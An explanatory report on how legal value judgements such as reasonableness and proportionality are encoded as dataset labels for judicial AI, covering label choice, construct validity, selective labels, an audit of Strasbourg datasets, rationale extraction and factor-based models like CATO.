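# How legal value judgements are turned into data for judicial AI, and where the conversion fails

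## What legal value judgements are and what turning them into data involves

A legal value judgement is a legal decision that applies an evaluative concept, such as fairness, proportionality, equity or reasonableness, to a particular case. A judge makes one when she decides that a driver took reasonable care, or that a ban on a march went further than public safety required. Before software can help with such decisions, someone must express them in a form that a program can store and compare. In most cases the system would provide decision support, which means it informs or advises a judge, who still makes the decision. Robert Buckland, a British politician and part-time judge, put most if not all of the judicial AI he reviewed in *AI, Judges and Judgement* in this group, and contrasted it with fully automated judging, where no human decides.

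### Rules and standards

Some legal norms need far less judgement than others. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrated the difference with speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule because a driver who exceeds it has broken the law, whatever the conditions. A law against driving "faster than is reasonable" would be a standard because a court would have to evaluate the driving in light of the weather, the traffic and the road. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while courts supply much of the content of a standard afterwards.

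A programmer can encode the speed limit in one line, but the standard doesn't list the conditions for meeting it. Whoever encodes the standard has to get that missing content elsewhere, usually from past decisions or from people hired to judge examples.

Many norms fall between these extremes. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California*, one of Korobkin's examples, a court had to decide when a contract may excuse a service provider from liability for its own negligence. The court named six relevant characteristics but did not say how much weight each one carries. Precedent can also make a standard more like a rule. For example, the law may require landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and one court may find that an apartment without heating fails the test. If later courts treat that decision as settling the matter, "no heating" has become a rule within the standard, though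 courts still judge leaky roofs and insects case by case. Norms like these are tempting material for a dataset because the law already names some of the features to record, but the weights are usually missing.

### Finding a fact and evaluating it

*Bolton v Stone* (1951) shows where the evaluation comes in. In August 1947 a batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck a Miss Stone on the road outside her house. She sued the club for negligence, and the final appeal went to the House of Lords. The fence was about 78 yards from the batsman, and its top was about 17 feet above the pitch. The evidence showed that about six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years. Neither side disputed the basic facts, though Lord Porter corrected the trial judge's figure of 90 yards for the distance to the fence.

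The courts had to decide whether the club was negligent to carry on playing when it knew all this. The trial judge thought it was not. The Court of Appeal reversed him by two votes to one, but the House of Lords restored his decision because a reasonable person would not have thought injury likely enough to guard against. Measurement could settle the argument about 78 or 90 yards, but not the one about negligence.

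In a dataset, "distance to fence: 78 yards" would be a descriptive label, which answers a question of fact. "Negligent: no" would be a normative label, which answers whether someone violated or satisfied a norm. Lord Porter called the negligence issue "a question of fact", but he meant that it was for the jury to decide, or for a judge sitting without one. Someone who sorted labels by the wording of the judgment would therefore misclassify negligence as descriptive.

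### The four values

*Reasonableness* measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* quotes the classic definition of negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man, guided by ordinary considerations, would do. English lawyers picture him as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, a London bus, and the UK Supreme Court described him as one of many legal fictions in *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014). Cooper's commentary for solicitors, *Road traffic accident update*, notes from that judgment that courts do not establish the reasonable person's views by evidence. He stands for the court's own conception of justice. A survey of real bus passengers would therefore yield only a proxy, a measurable substitute for the thing one wants to know.

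*Fairness* has at least two legal senses, procedural fairness and equal treatment. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision was made. The Hong Kong legal information service CLIC, in *principle of natural justice*, lists a fair hearing and an impartial decision-maker as typical requirements. It also summarises the House of Lords' decision in *Doody*, which held that standards of fairness change over time and should not be applied by rote in every situation. On equal treatment, *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if the criterion has a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and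 appropriate, so assessing equal treatment also requires a value judgement.

*Proportionality* is the test courts apply to measures that limit a right. *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* recounts the four questions English courts ask, which are roughly whether the measure has a legitimate aim, is suitable, is necessary, and strikes an acceptable balance.

*Equity* here means justice in the individual case. A judge appeals to it when a general rule would produce an unjust result on unusual facts. Shen (2019), in *The Function and Limitation of Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that equity depends on value judgement, which draws on the judge's emotion and experience and so leaves room for intuition and prejudice. Shen expects data analysis to help judges check themselves, but doubts that data can represent the full context of a case.

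### What a machine-readable judgement looks like

A label is the value a dataset records for a case or passage. Developers train a model to reproduce the label or test the model against it. A label they treat as correct is called a gold label. The table shows what different datasets might record for *Bolton v Stone*.

| Form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome label | Claimant loses |
| Marked passage | The sentences on how rarely a ball cleared the fence |
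| Factor | "Risk of injury was remote", which favours the club |
| Score | 0.67 for negligence in the Court of Appeal (two judges of three) |
| Weight | A number for how much the remoteness of the risk counts |
| Written reasons as a reference answer | Lord Porter's opinion, for comparison with a model's explanation |

Outcome labels are the simplest kind, though they vary in detail. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), built from UK employment tribunal cases, has four: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". Even outcome labels take some interpretation. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which also covers the employment tribunal, annotators are instructed to look past the judge's wording. If the judge "dismissed" a claim after finding at a full hearing that it had no merit, the correct label is "failed on merits".

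A dataset can also record the reasons for an outcome, using passages that a person or a model has marked as justifying the result. Together these passages form the rationale. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a project on Indian judgments, records the appellant's success as 1 or failure as 0 and pairs it with an explanation built on key sentences. Other judgements are recorded as quantities or sets of labels. The survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) describes systems that predict a prison term as a number and charges as labels, several of which can apply at once. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) tried turning the votes of seven European human rights judges into a score, so that five votes for a violation became 5/7, or about 0.71. They warn that such an average hides the disagreement among the judges.

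A factor is a recurring type of fact that favours one side in a class of disputes. Factors resemble the points lawyers argue, which makes a program's output easier to explain. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) reports that factor-based programs for American trade secrets cases predicted up to 92% of outcomes without machine learning. Another program predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions from details such as the date and the lower court involved, but its predictions came with no legal reasons.

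All these forms can be used for training, for evaluation and for retrieval, which means searching for similar earlier cases. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) made retrieval part of a model that forecasts the outcomes of American civil lawsuits. For each filing, they found the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar resolved cases and recorded how often plaintiffs had won them. The model's five most informative inputs came from those win rates.

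### Predicting, describing and advising

A system built on such labels may aim to predict what a court will do. Its prediction is correct if it matches the court's decision, whatever the court's reasons, and a fair test may use only information that existed before the decision. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers in the field and found only 12 with suitable data. Most of the others used the "facts" sections of finished judgments, which judges write with the outcome in view. Medvedeva and McBride cite one experiment in which the best model scored 0.92 out of 1 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts available beforehand. They would call work on finished judgments "categorisation" and reserve "forecasting" for undecided cases.

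Another aim is to describe how courts reason. A correct outcome is weak evidence that a program does this, since it can reach that outcome through reasoning no judge would accept. The better test is whether the factors and rationales in the output match the reasons courts gave.

The most ambitious aim is to advise what a court ought to decide. *Bolton v Stone* shows how this can differ from predicting what it will decide. A forecast in 1949 that the Court of Appeal would find for Miss Stone would have been correct, but it would have been wrong as advice, judged by the House of Lords' later ruling that the club was not liable. Bex and Prakken argue that a judge needs legal reasons, so a predicted outcome is useful in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification. They accept that judges have good reason to look at what colleagues decided in similar cases. But they object that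 a success rate across many cases does not show whether the case at hand is easy or hard, so the judge still has to study it as usual to find out.

Winter is more hopeful, and thinks AI only has to do better than human judges, who are also biased. His main evidence is a bail algorithm that, in simulations, cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That is a serious result, but the algorithm predicted events that researchers could later observe, at least for the defendants whom judges released. Comparing AI with human judges is much harder for value judgements, because no later event confirms that a measure was disproportionate, and people first have to agree on which answer is better.

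### Training a model and reading its scores

Most of the machine-learning systems above use supervised learning. Developers give a model many labelled cases, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs come closer to the labels. They then test it on cases it has not seen. Steging and Zbiegień, for example, trained on human rights judgments from before 2015 and tested on later ones.

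Accuracy is the share of test cases a model gets right, and it can make a model look better than it is. If 70 of 100 cases ended in a finding that the state violated a right, a program that always answers "violation" is 70% accurate. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer. A model that correctly identifies 60 of the 70 violations and 15 of the 30 non-violations is 75% accurate, only five points above the baseline.

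Recall is the share of cases with a given label that the model finds, so it shows which kinds of case the model gets wrong. The model found 60 of 70 violations, or 86%, but only 15 of 30 non-violations, or 50%. Precision is the share of the model's answers of a given kind that are right. The model answered "no violation" 25 times and was right 15 times, a precision of 60%.

Lera and colleagues' model correctly classified 61% of the court documents in its test, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common outcome. It correctly identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled but only 40% of those from cases the plaintiff won. A plaintiff's lawyer couldn't tell from the 61% how often the model misses a winning case.

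These scores all assume that the gold labels are right. One check is inter-annotator agreement, how far people who label the same material agree. Suppose two lawyers each read 100 cases and decide whether the defendant acted reasonably. They agree on 80. That sounds high, but if each of them answers "reasonable" 80 times, they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Chance alone would give 64 shared "reasonable" answers (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 shared "unreasonable" ones (0.2 × 0.2), 68 in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

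kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, both lawyers answered "unreasonable" in 10 cases and they split on 20, so they disagreed on 20 of the 30 cases that at least one of them thought unreasonable. If each lawyer had given the two answers equally often, chance would have produced 50 matches, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappa does not distinguish disagreements caused by careless reading from those caused by a standard that allows more than one defensible answer.

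### The steps of the conversion

For a system meant to help with negligence cases like Miss Stone's, the work would run in this order:

1. The developers choose what a label records, such as the final outcome, the trial judge's view or each judge's vote, and which past decisions to take it from.
2. They break the value into parts that someone can code. For reasonable care these might include the likelihood of injury and the cost of a higher fence.
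3. Lawyers or other annotators apply the labels under written instructions, and the developers measure how far they agree.
4. The developers train a model on some of the labelled cases and test it on others.
5. A court puts the output in front of a judge, as a prediction, a list of similar cases or a recommendation.
6. The court and outside reviewers look for errors, and the parties get a way to challenge what the system produced.

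## Choosing what a label records, and taking labels from past decisions

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. A developer who wants a model to assess whether trials were fair could train it on thousands of the court's judgments, but would first have to decide what the label on each case records. The label could record the outcome, the reasons the court gave, something that happened after the decision, or a new judgement someone makes for the dataset.

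### What a label can record

Outcomes are the easiest labels to get, because courts have already produced them and a program can often read them from the end of the judgment. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) brings together four court datasets, three of which use outcome labels. European Court of Human Rights cases are labelled with the articles violated, Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions with "approval" or "dismissal", and Chinese criminal cases with the prison term, sorted into six bands. These labels simplify the decisions. The Swiss label counts a request that succeeded only in part as approved. The Chinese bands are used as a measure of the crime's severity, although a court may also adjust a sentence because of a confession or an earlier conviction.

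Labels that record the court's reasons come closer to the value judgement itself. *VECHR* (2023), a dataset on vulnerable applicants, uses labels by the legal scholar Heri, who searched Strasbourg documents on Article 3 (the ban on torture and inhuman treatment) for words such as "vulnerable". She marked a case only if the court had relied on vulnerability in its own reasoning, not if the word had its everyday meaning or came only from a third party. This takes far more reading than copying outcomes, since her search returned 1,147 results. But the reasons also take up most of a court's drafting time. Clerks consulted for *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) estimated their share at about 85%, with 10% for the facts and 5% for the outcome. In criminal cases they put the reasons at 50%. Published reasons may still omit things that influenced the judges, because a court writes them to justify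 its decision.

A label that records a later event does not depend on the judge's opinion. American judges who decide on bail must consider whether a defendant will return to court, and the records show whether released defendants did. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises the New York bail research that Winter relied on, in which simple models predicted missed court dates better than judges. If the label had been the judge's own decision, no model could have outscored the judges, because the score would have measured agreement with them. Labels of this kind only work where the decision depends on a prediction, so they cannot be used for fair-trial cases.

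A developer who collects new judgements can ask annotators exactly the question the model should answer, choose which documents they see, and include disputes that never reached a court. But the annotators' answers have no legal authority, and lawyers' time is expensive.

### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow terms from the social sciences to describe the gap between a concept and its measure. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income. Construct validity is how well the resulting measure captures the concept it is named after. For example, a measure based on income alone would understate the status of an artist with great wealth and a low income, even if the income figure were accurate.

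Their clearest example comes from American healthcare. Programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex needs used models to choose whom to enrol, and many of these models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. When researchers analysed one of these models, they found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. A model can predict costs very well and still choose the wrong patients. Using re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending raises a similar problem.

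*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for what the decision-maker cares about and Y for the proxy in the data. A test score measures how well the model's output matches Y, so it is evidence about Y* only if someone has shown that Y tracks Y*. A larger test set does not help to show this.

Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into seven aspects, and several apply directly to a label such as "violation of Article 6" when a developer uses it to measure unfair trials:

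- Content validity asks whether the label covers the relevant parts of the concept and nothing else. If some cases carry "no violation" because the applicant missed a deadline, the label partly measures punctuality. The developer also has to state which sense of fairness the label covers.
- Convergent validity asks whether the label agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, such as the views of lawyers who read the same files.
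- Discriminant validity asks whether the label follows something it should not, such as whether the applicant could afford a lawyer.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure, for example if a court starts to treat a low score as a reason to reject applications.

Developers often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the questions in legal benchmarks come from material that lawyers have already organised, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can help someone who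 has no lawyer.

An Australian dispute described in *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics* (Cesta, 2024) shows the risk of treating an outcome count as a measure of something else. A man whose migration case Judge Street had rejected in 2015 appealed on the ground of bias. His evidence included a sworn statement that the judge had rejected 252 of 254 such applications. The appeal failed, but the Australian media reported the figure widely. A rejection rate is poor evidence of bias without knowing how many of the applications deserved to succeed. Researchers later counted 830 rejections in 844 cases and found that higher courts had overturned 91 of those rejections. The number overturned is more informative, because another court had found fault with those decisions, but it doesn't cover rejections that nobody appealed.

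### Cases missing from court records

Settled disputes usually leave no judgment to label. Parties do not settle at random, so excluding these disputes skews the sample. Developers who include them have to choose labels without knowing what the court would have decided, a problem Steging and Zbiegień call label indeterminacy.

Strasbourg has an even larger gap. The court declares an application inadmissible if it fails certain entry conditions, for example because the applicant has not first tried the national courts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) puts the share of inadmissible applications at around 90%. Single judges decide most of them, and *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) notes that these decisions do not appear in HUDOC, the court's public database. Among the Article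 6 cases in the *European Court of Human Right Open Data project* (2018), 3,143 of 3,491 (90%) ended in a finding of a violation. A model trained on such data learns from applications that met the entry conditions, so it would greatly overestimate the chances of someone who has not yet applied.

Selection also affects which kinds of question a dataset contains. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that the US and Swiss supreme courts generally hear only controversial or complex cases. A model trained to assess reasonableness on these courts' judgments would have few examples of the easy cases that make up most of a lower court's work.

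### Facts written after the decision

Medvedeva and McBride found that most prediction studies use facts taken from finished judgments. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that this is hard to avoid because the facts of a case, in the legal sense, are what the judge accepts as proven after hearing the evidence, and judges usually settle them only when they reach judgment.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* measured how much this helps a model, using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The summaries were meant to leave out the outcome, but annotators found wording that revealed it in about a quarter of the test claims. The researchers then had a language model check the 5,000 most common three-word phrases, and it flagged 200 that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to".

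A model trained on all the phrases had a macro-F1 of 0.623. (F1 combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 gives each label equal weight.) A model that saw only the 200 flagged phrases reached 0.561, above the roughly 0.51 of legal experts who had the same summaries as the models. But retraining without the flagged phrases only lowered the score from 0.623 to 0.616.

The researchers take this as a sign that finished judgments remain usable after an audit, which seems a little generous. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor on what counted as a giveaway only 53% of the time. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of claim than a giveaway. Deleting phrases also cannot undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention.

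### Dissents and appeals

An outcome label is the same for a unanimous decision and a nine-to-eight decision. This loss is avoidable in Strasbourg because the court states its votes in a standard form at the end of each judgment. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) describes a program that extracts the votes by matching text patterns. The program reached an F1 of 0.98 in a final check on 20 cases.

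A developer who keeps the votes must still decide how to use them. Most Strasbourg cases go to a Chamber of seven judges, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, whose rulings are final. Steging and Zbiegień treated Grand Chamber rulings as correct and Chamber outcomes as uncertain, then compared nine ways of labelling the Chamber cases. One used the average vote described earlier, another marked a violation if even one judge had voted for it, and a third kept only unanimous cases. On a scale where 1 means a violation, the model's average prediction for one case was 0.93 under the one-judge rule and 0.02 under the unanimous-only rule. The researchers could find nothing about the case that explained the gap.

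The test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied widely between training runs, so the study cannot establish which method is best. But it shows that a choice developers rarely report can reverse a model's answer.

### Outcomes that the decision itself hides

Labels based on later events also have gaps, because earlier human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. If a judge refuses bail, the defendant waits in jail, and no one can observe whether they would have returned to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate this problem, known as selective labels.

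*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studies 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were refused bail have a missed court date on record, usually because they escaped or died. A model trained on these labels without correction could rate the people judges most wanted to detain as the safest to release.

They compared five ways of handling the detained defendants:

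| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded labels | All of them would have returned to court |
| Count every detention as a missed date | None of them would have returned |
| Leave them out | Detained defendants are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judge |
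| Copy the label from similar released defendants | The measure of similarity is sound |

Nobody can check these assumptions against the data, and some look doubtful. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) points out that judges probably use information that is never recorded, such as a defendant's demeanour. Defendants who look alike in the data may therefore have differed in ways the judge could see.

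Test scores did not help choose between the methods either. On cases with known outcomes, all the methods scored between about 10 and 11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

### An audit of Strasbourg labels

Developers can copy an outcome wrongly even when the court has published it. Namazov and colleagues checked two published Strasbourg datasets that label cases as "violation" or "non-violation". In the older one, which Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras released in 2019, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation" were real non-violations.

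Most of the others, 2,636 cases, were wholly or partly inadmissible. When the court declares a case inadmissible, it does not examine whether the state violated the applicant's rights, so the label recorded a judgement the court had never made. The auditors also found cases where the court had ruled that there was a violation but the conclusion lacked the keywords the developers had searched for.

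A model trained on these labels could get many "non-violations" right just by recognising inadmissible applications. The test set would not have exposed this, because only 382 of its 1,024 "non-violations" were real. The second dataset, from 2021, was much cleaner, since 726 of the 762 "non-violations" in its training set were real. *FairLex* includes this later version.

Namazov and colleagues then built a new dataset. They downloaded about 390,000 cases from HUDOC and kept the 89,000 that were in English and had usable metadata. A legal expert helped them write filters for the court's conclusions. They dropped cases that the court had declared inadmissible, struck off its list or found to be outside its jurisdiction. If the conclusion mentioned an award to the applicant, they counted the case as a violation even if the word "violation" was missing. They also removed cases where the court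 found the same article both violated and respected, which can happen because one article may contain several guarantees. This makes the labels cleaner but excludes some cases in which the court reached a mixed view.

This left 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations. For their experiments they used all the non-violations and an equal number of violations. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model already trained on legal texts, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. It scored 0.83 on Article 8, the right to private and family life, and 0.76 on Article 6.

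### Why correct outcomes do not supply reasons

The new labels are far more accurate, but each is still a single yes or no. Suppose one applicant wins under Article 6 because her case took eleven years, and another because his judge had a financial interest in the result. Both cases get the label "violation". A model can predict both labels correctly without learning either reason, and its accuracy and F1 scores would not reveal this. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of legal benchmarks in general.

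Namazov and colleagues tried to find out which passages their model relied on, using two methods of extracting rationales. The first, MaRC, gives every token (a word or part of a word) a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends the text with blanks:

masked text = λ × original + (1 − λ) × blank

It then adjusts the λ values to minimise

−L(kept text) + L(removed text) + penalty for length + penalty for fragmentation

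Here L is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own prediction. The method therefore looks for short, connected passages that are enough to produce the prediction and without which the model would not make it. The second method, ISR, scores the text in seven ways, one of them random, and tries passages of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the combination of scoring method and length whose passage changes the model's output most when masked.

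Two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, then test how closely the passages match the model's behaviour. Suppose the model is 90% confident in its prediction when it sees the full text, 70% when it sees only the extracted passages, and 50% when it sees a blank page. The passages recover 20 of the 40 points lost on the blank page, so their sufficiency is 0.5. If removing them from the full text lowers confidence to 60%, the model loses 30 of those 40 points, so their comprehensiveness is 0.75. The researchers also measured the model's F1 score on the passages alone and on the text without them.

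| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, passages only | F1, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC looks clearly better on the first two measures. ISR did better in a further test, in which the researchers removed equal shares of the text and retrained the model. But all these tests compare the passages with the model's own behaviour, so even a perfect score would not show that the passages are good legal reasons.

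For that, the researchers used two legal experts and ten cases, five under each article, in which the court had found a violation. Expert A read the facts, knowing which article the court had found violated but not the court's reasoning, and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Expert B then read only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR and Expert A, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

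The passages from ISR failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Expert A had mostly marked whole paragraphs, which preserved the order of events. The researchers describe these passages as far more sufficient, even though they were shorter in total (3,959 tokens, against 5,183 for MaRC). In an earlier pilot on five other cases, the experts judged passages one at a time and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

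The evidence is thin because it comes from ten cases, all of them violations, and one final evaluator. The model may have relied on patterns with no legal meaning, or it may have found sensible ones that the extraction methods broke into meaningless fragments. Either way, a judge gets no usable reason, but a developer would have to fix a different part of the system in each case.

The researchers also tested whether language models could replace Expert B. The best of three, Llama 3.1, reached a kappa of 0.40 with the expert on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71) and 0.29 on whether the passages supported the outcome. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

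For now, reliable labels for reasons depend on people like Expert A and are expensive. Namazov and colleagues say that evaluating their ten cases was part of an expert study that cost thousands of euros. The 2021 Strasbourg dataset has outcome labels for about 11,000 cases, but an expert marked only 50 rationales for it.

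## Writing values as factors and priorities

Researchers in AI and law encoded the reasons for decisions by hand decades before anyone trained a language model on outcomes from the European Court of Human Rights. An expert lists the factors that matter in one field of law, records which side each factor favours and which value it serves, and works out from decided cases which values the courts put first. This takes far more work per case than recording only the outcome, but it gives a stated reason for every result.

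### Factors in HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s to generate arguments about American trade secret disputes, in which a company accuses someone of taking its confidential information. The program described cases by dimensions, which are scales running from facts that help one side to facts that help the other. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach students to argue from cases. It used factors, which are either present or absent. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 CATO factors, 13 for each side. The table shows four of them, with the reasons given in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025).

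| Factor | Favours | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff revealed the information while negotiating with the defendant | Defendant | The plaintiff gave its property away |
| The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to switch jobs, apparently to get the information | Plaintiff | The defendant used improper means |
| The employee now being sued developed the product alone | Defendant | He should have rights in his own invention |
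| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | The plaintiff took reasonable steps to protect its property |

Both programs use such features to argue from precedent. Suppose a company made a rival sign a nondisclosure agreement and then revealed its secret in negotiations. The company can cite an earlier case that had both features and that the plaintiff won. The rival can distinguish that case, perhaps because the earlier defendant had also bribed an employee, or cite a counterexample that the defendant won. CATO adds other arguments, such as citing cases that plaintiffs won even though they too had revealed their secrets in negotiations.

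Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003) point out in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* that HYPO finds the differences between two cases but gives no grounds for deciding whether a difference matters. CATO can generate arguments that a difference is important or unimportant, but the user still has to judge them.

### From factors to values

In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed using the purposes of the law to decide cases that have no precedent. As Ceci and Bianculli summarise the proposal in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, the court should ask which social purposes a decision for each side would promote, and choose the outcome that better serves the prevailing values. Bench-Capon argued in *Truth and Consequence* (2001) that purposes also give precedents more predictive power.

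Berman and Hafner's example has become the standard one in the field. It consists of three cases in which someone was pursuing wild animals and the defendant interfered:

- In *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued and lost.
- In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707), Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond and shooting them. Hickeringill fired guns to scare them away, out of malice. Keeble sued and won.
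- In *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844), Young was closing his nets around some fish when Hitchens, also a commercial fisherman, sped into the gap and caught them. Young sued and lost.

Bench-Capon and Sartor code the cases with four factors and three values.

| Factor | Favours | Value it serves | *Pierson* | *Keeble* | *Young* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did not possess the animal | Defendant | Less litigation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
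| Plaintiff was earning a living | Plaintiff | Productivity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Property rights | No | Yes | No |
| Defendant was earning a living | Defendant | Productivity | No | No | Yes |

A rule that requires possession discourages litigation because it is clearer than one based on pursuit. If a hunter could claim an animal he had merely chased, anyone who lost his quarry to another hunter might sue and say that he saw it first.

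### Reading priorities from the cases

In Bench-Capon and Sartor's model, a rule links one or more factors favouring one side to a win for that side. A rule's strength depends on the values it serves, and a stronger rule for the other side can defeat it.

*Keeble* shows how a decision reveals a priority. Keeble did not possess the ducks, which favours Hickeringill, but he was earning a living, which favours Keeble. Keeble won. Anyone who explains the case by these two factors must therefore accept that

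"earning a living, so the plaintiff wins" > "no possession, so the defendant wins"

where > means "takes priority over". Replacing each rule with its value gives

productivity > less litigation

A theory is a choice of cases, factors, rules and priorities. It explains a case if one of its rules gives the right outcome and no rule for the other side defeats that rule. If two opposing rules apply and neither has priority, they defeat each other and the theory gives no outcome.

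Bench-Capon and Sartor then treat *Young* as undecided and let each side build theories about it:

| Theory for | Factors used | Priorities needed | Where the priorities come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchens | No possession | None | The theory cites only *Pierson* and leaves out *Keeble* |
| Young | No possession, plaintiff's living | Productivity > less litigation | *Keeble* |
| Hitchens | No possession, plaintiff's living, own land | Productivity and property together > less litigation; less litigation > productivity | *Keeble* for the first, no case for the second |
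| Hitchens | No possession, both men's livings | Productivity > less litigation; productivity and less litigation together > productivity | *Keeble* for the first, no case for the second |

The third theory explains Keeble's win in a way that doesn't help Young, because Keeble had two factors on his side and Young had only one. But it needs a priority that no precedent supports and that serves only to make Hitchens win. The fourth theory also goes beyond the precedents, but its extra priority is easier to accept, because a win for Hitchens would serve both productivity and less litigation, while a win for Young would serve only productivity. Berman and Hafner thought the judges had reasoned roughly like this. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept the step in most cases, but not as a general law, since promoting two incompatible values can be worse than promoting one.

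### A new case

Suppose someone hunts ducks for a living, as Keeble did, but on common land, and a neighbour maliciously scares them off. The hunter does not possess the ducks, but he is earning a living. Under the fourth theory, productivity takes priority over less litigation, so the hunter wins.

The neighbour can reply that Keeble's land mattered too. If it did, *Keeble* only shows that productivity and property rights together outrank less litigation. It doesn't settle what happens when productivity stands alone. Two orders then fit all three decisions, and they give opposite results:

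- If productivity > less litigation, the hunter wins.
- If less litigation > productivity, the neighbour wins.

Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest several ways to compare theories. A good theory explains many cases, is consistent, uses few factors and relies on few priorities that no case supports. But a theory with few factors is also easy to attack, because an opponent can bring in a factor it left out, as the neighbour does here. They conclude that choosing between a simple theory and a more complete one requires going back to the full text of the decisions. In this example, the coded data is enough to identify the question a judge would have to answer, but not to answer it. More precedents would help only if some of them set productivity against less litigation without property rights on either side.

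### Value-based argumentation

A related method starts from whole arguments. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung represented a dispute as a network in which some arguments attack others. An argument survives if accepted arguments defend it against its attackers. Two arguments that attack each other may end in deadlock. *AF-XRAY* (2025) demonstrates this with two opposing arguments from *Pierson v Post*, "mere pursuit is not enough" and "bodily seizure is not necessary". Its software displays two solutions, one for each argument, and shows which attacks must be set aside to reach either.

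Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation breaks such a deadlock by attaching a value to each argument and ranking the values. An attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's. In *Pierson*, the argument that mere pursuit is not enough serves legal clarity, while the opposing argument could serve the social benefits of hunting. A court that ranks clarity higher will find for Pierson. *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* applies the method to a body of case law, and *Representation of Case Law as an Argumentation Framework* adds further wild-animal cases to the original three.

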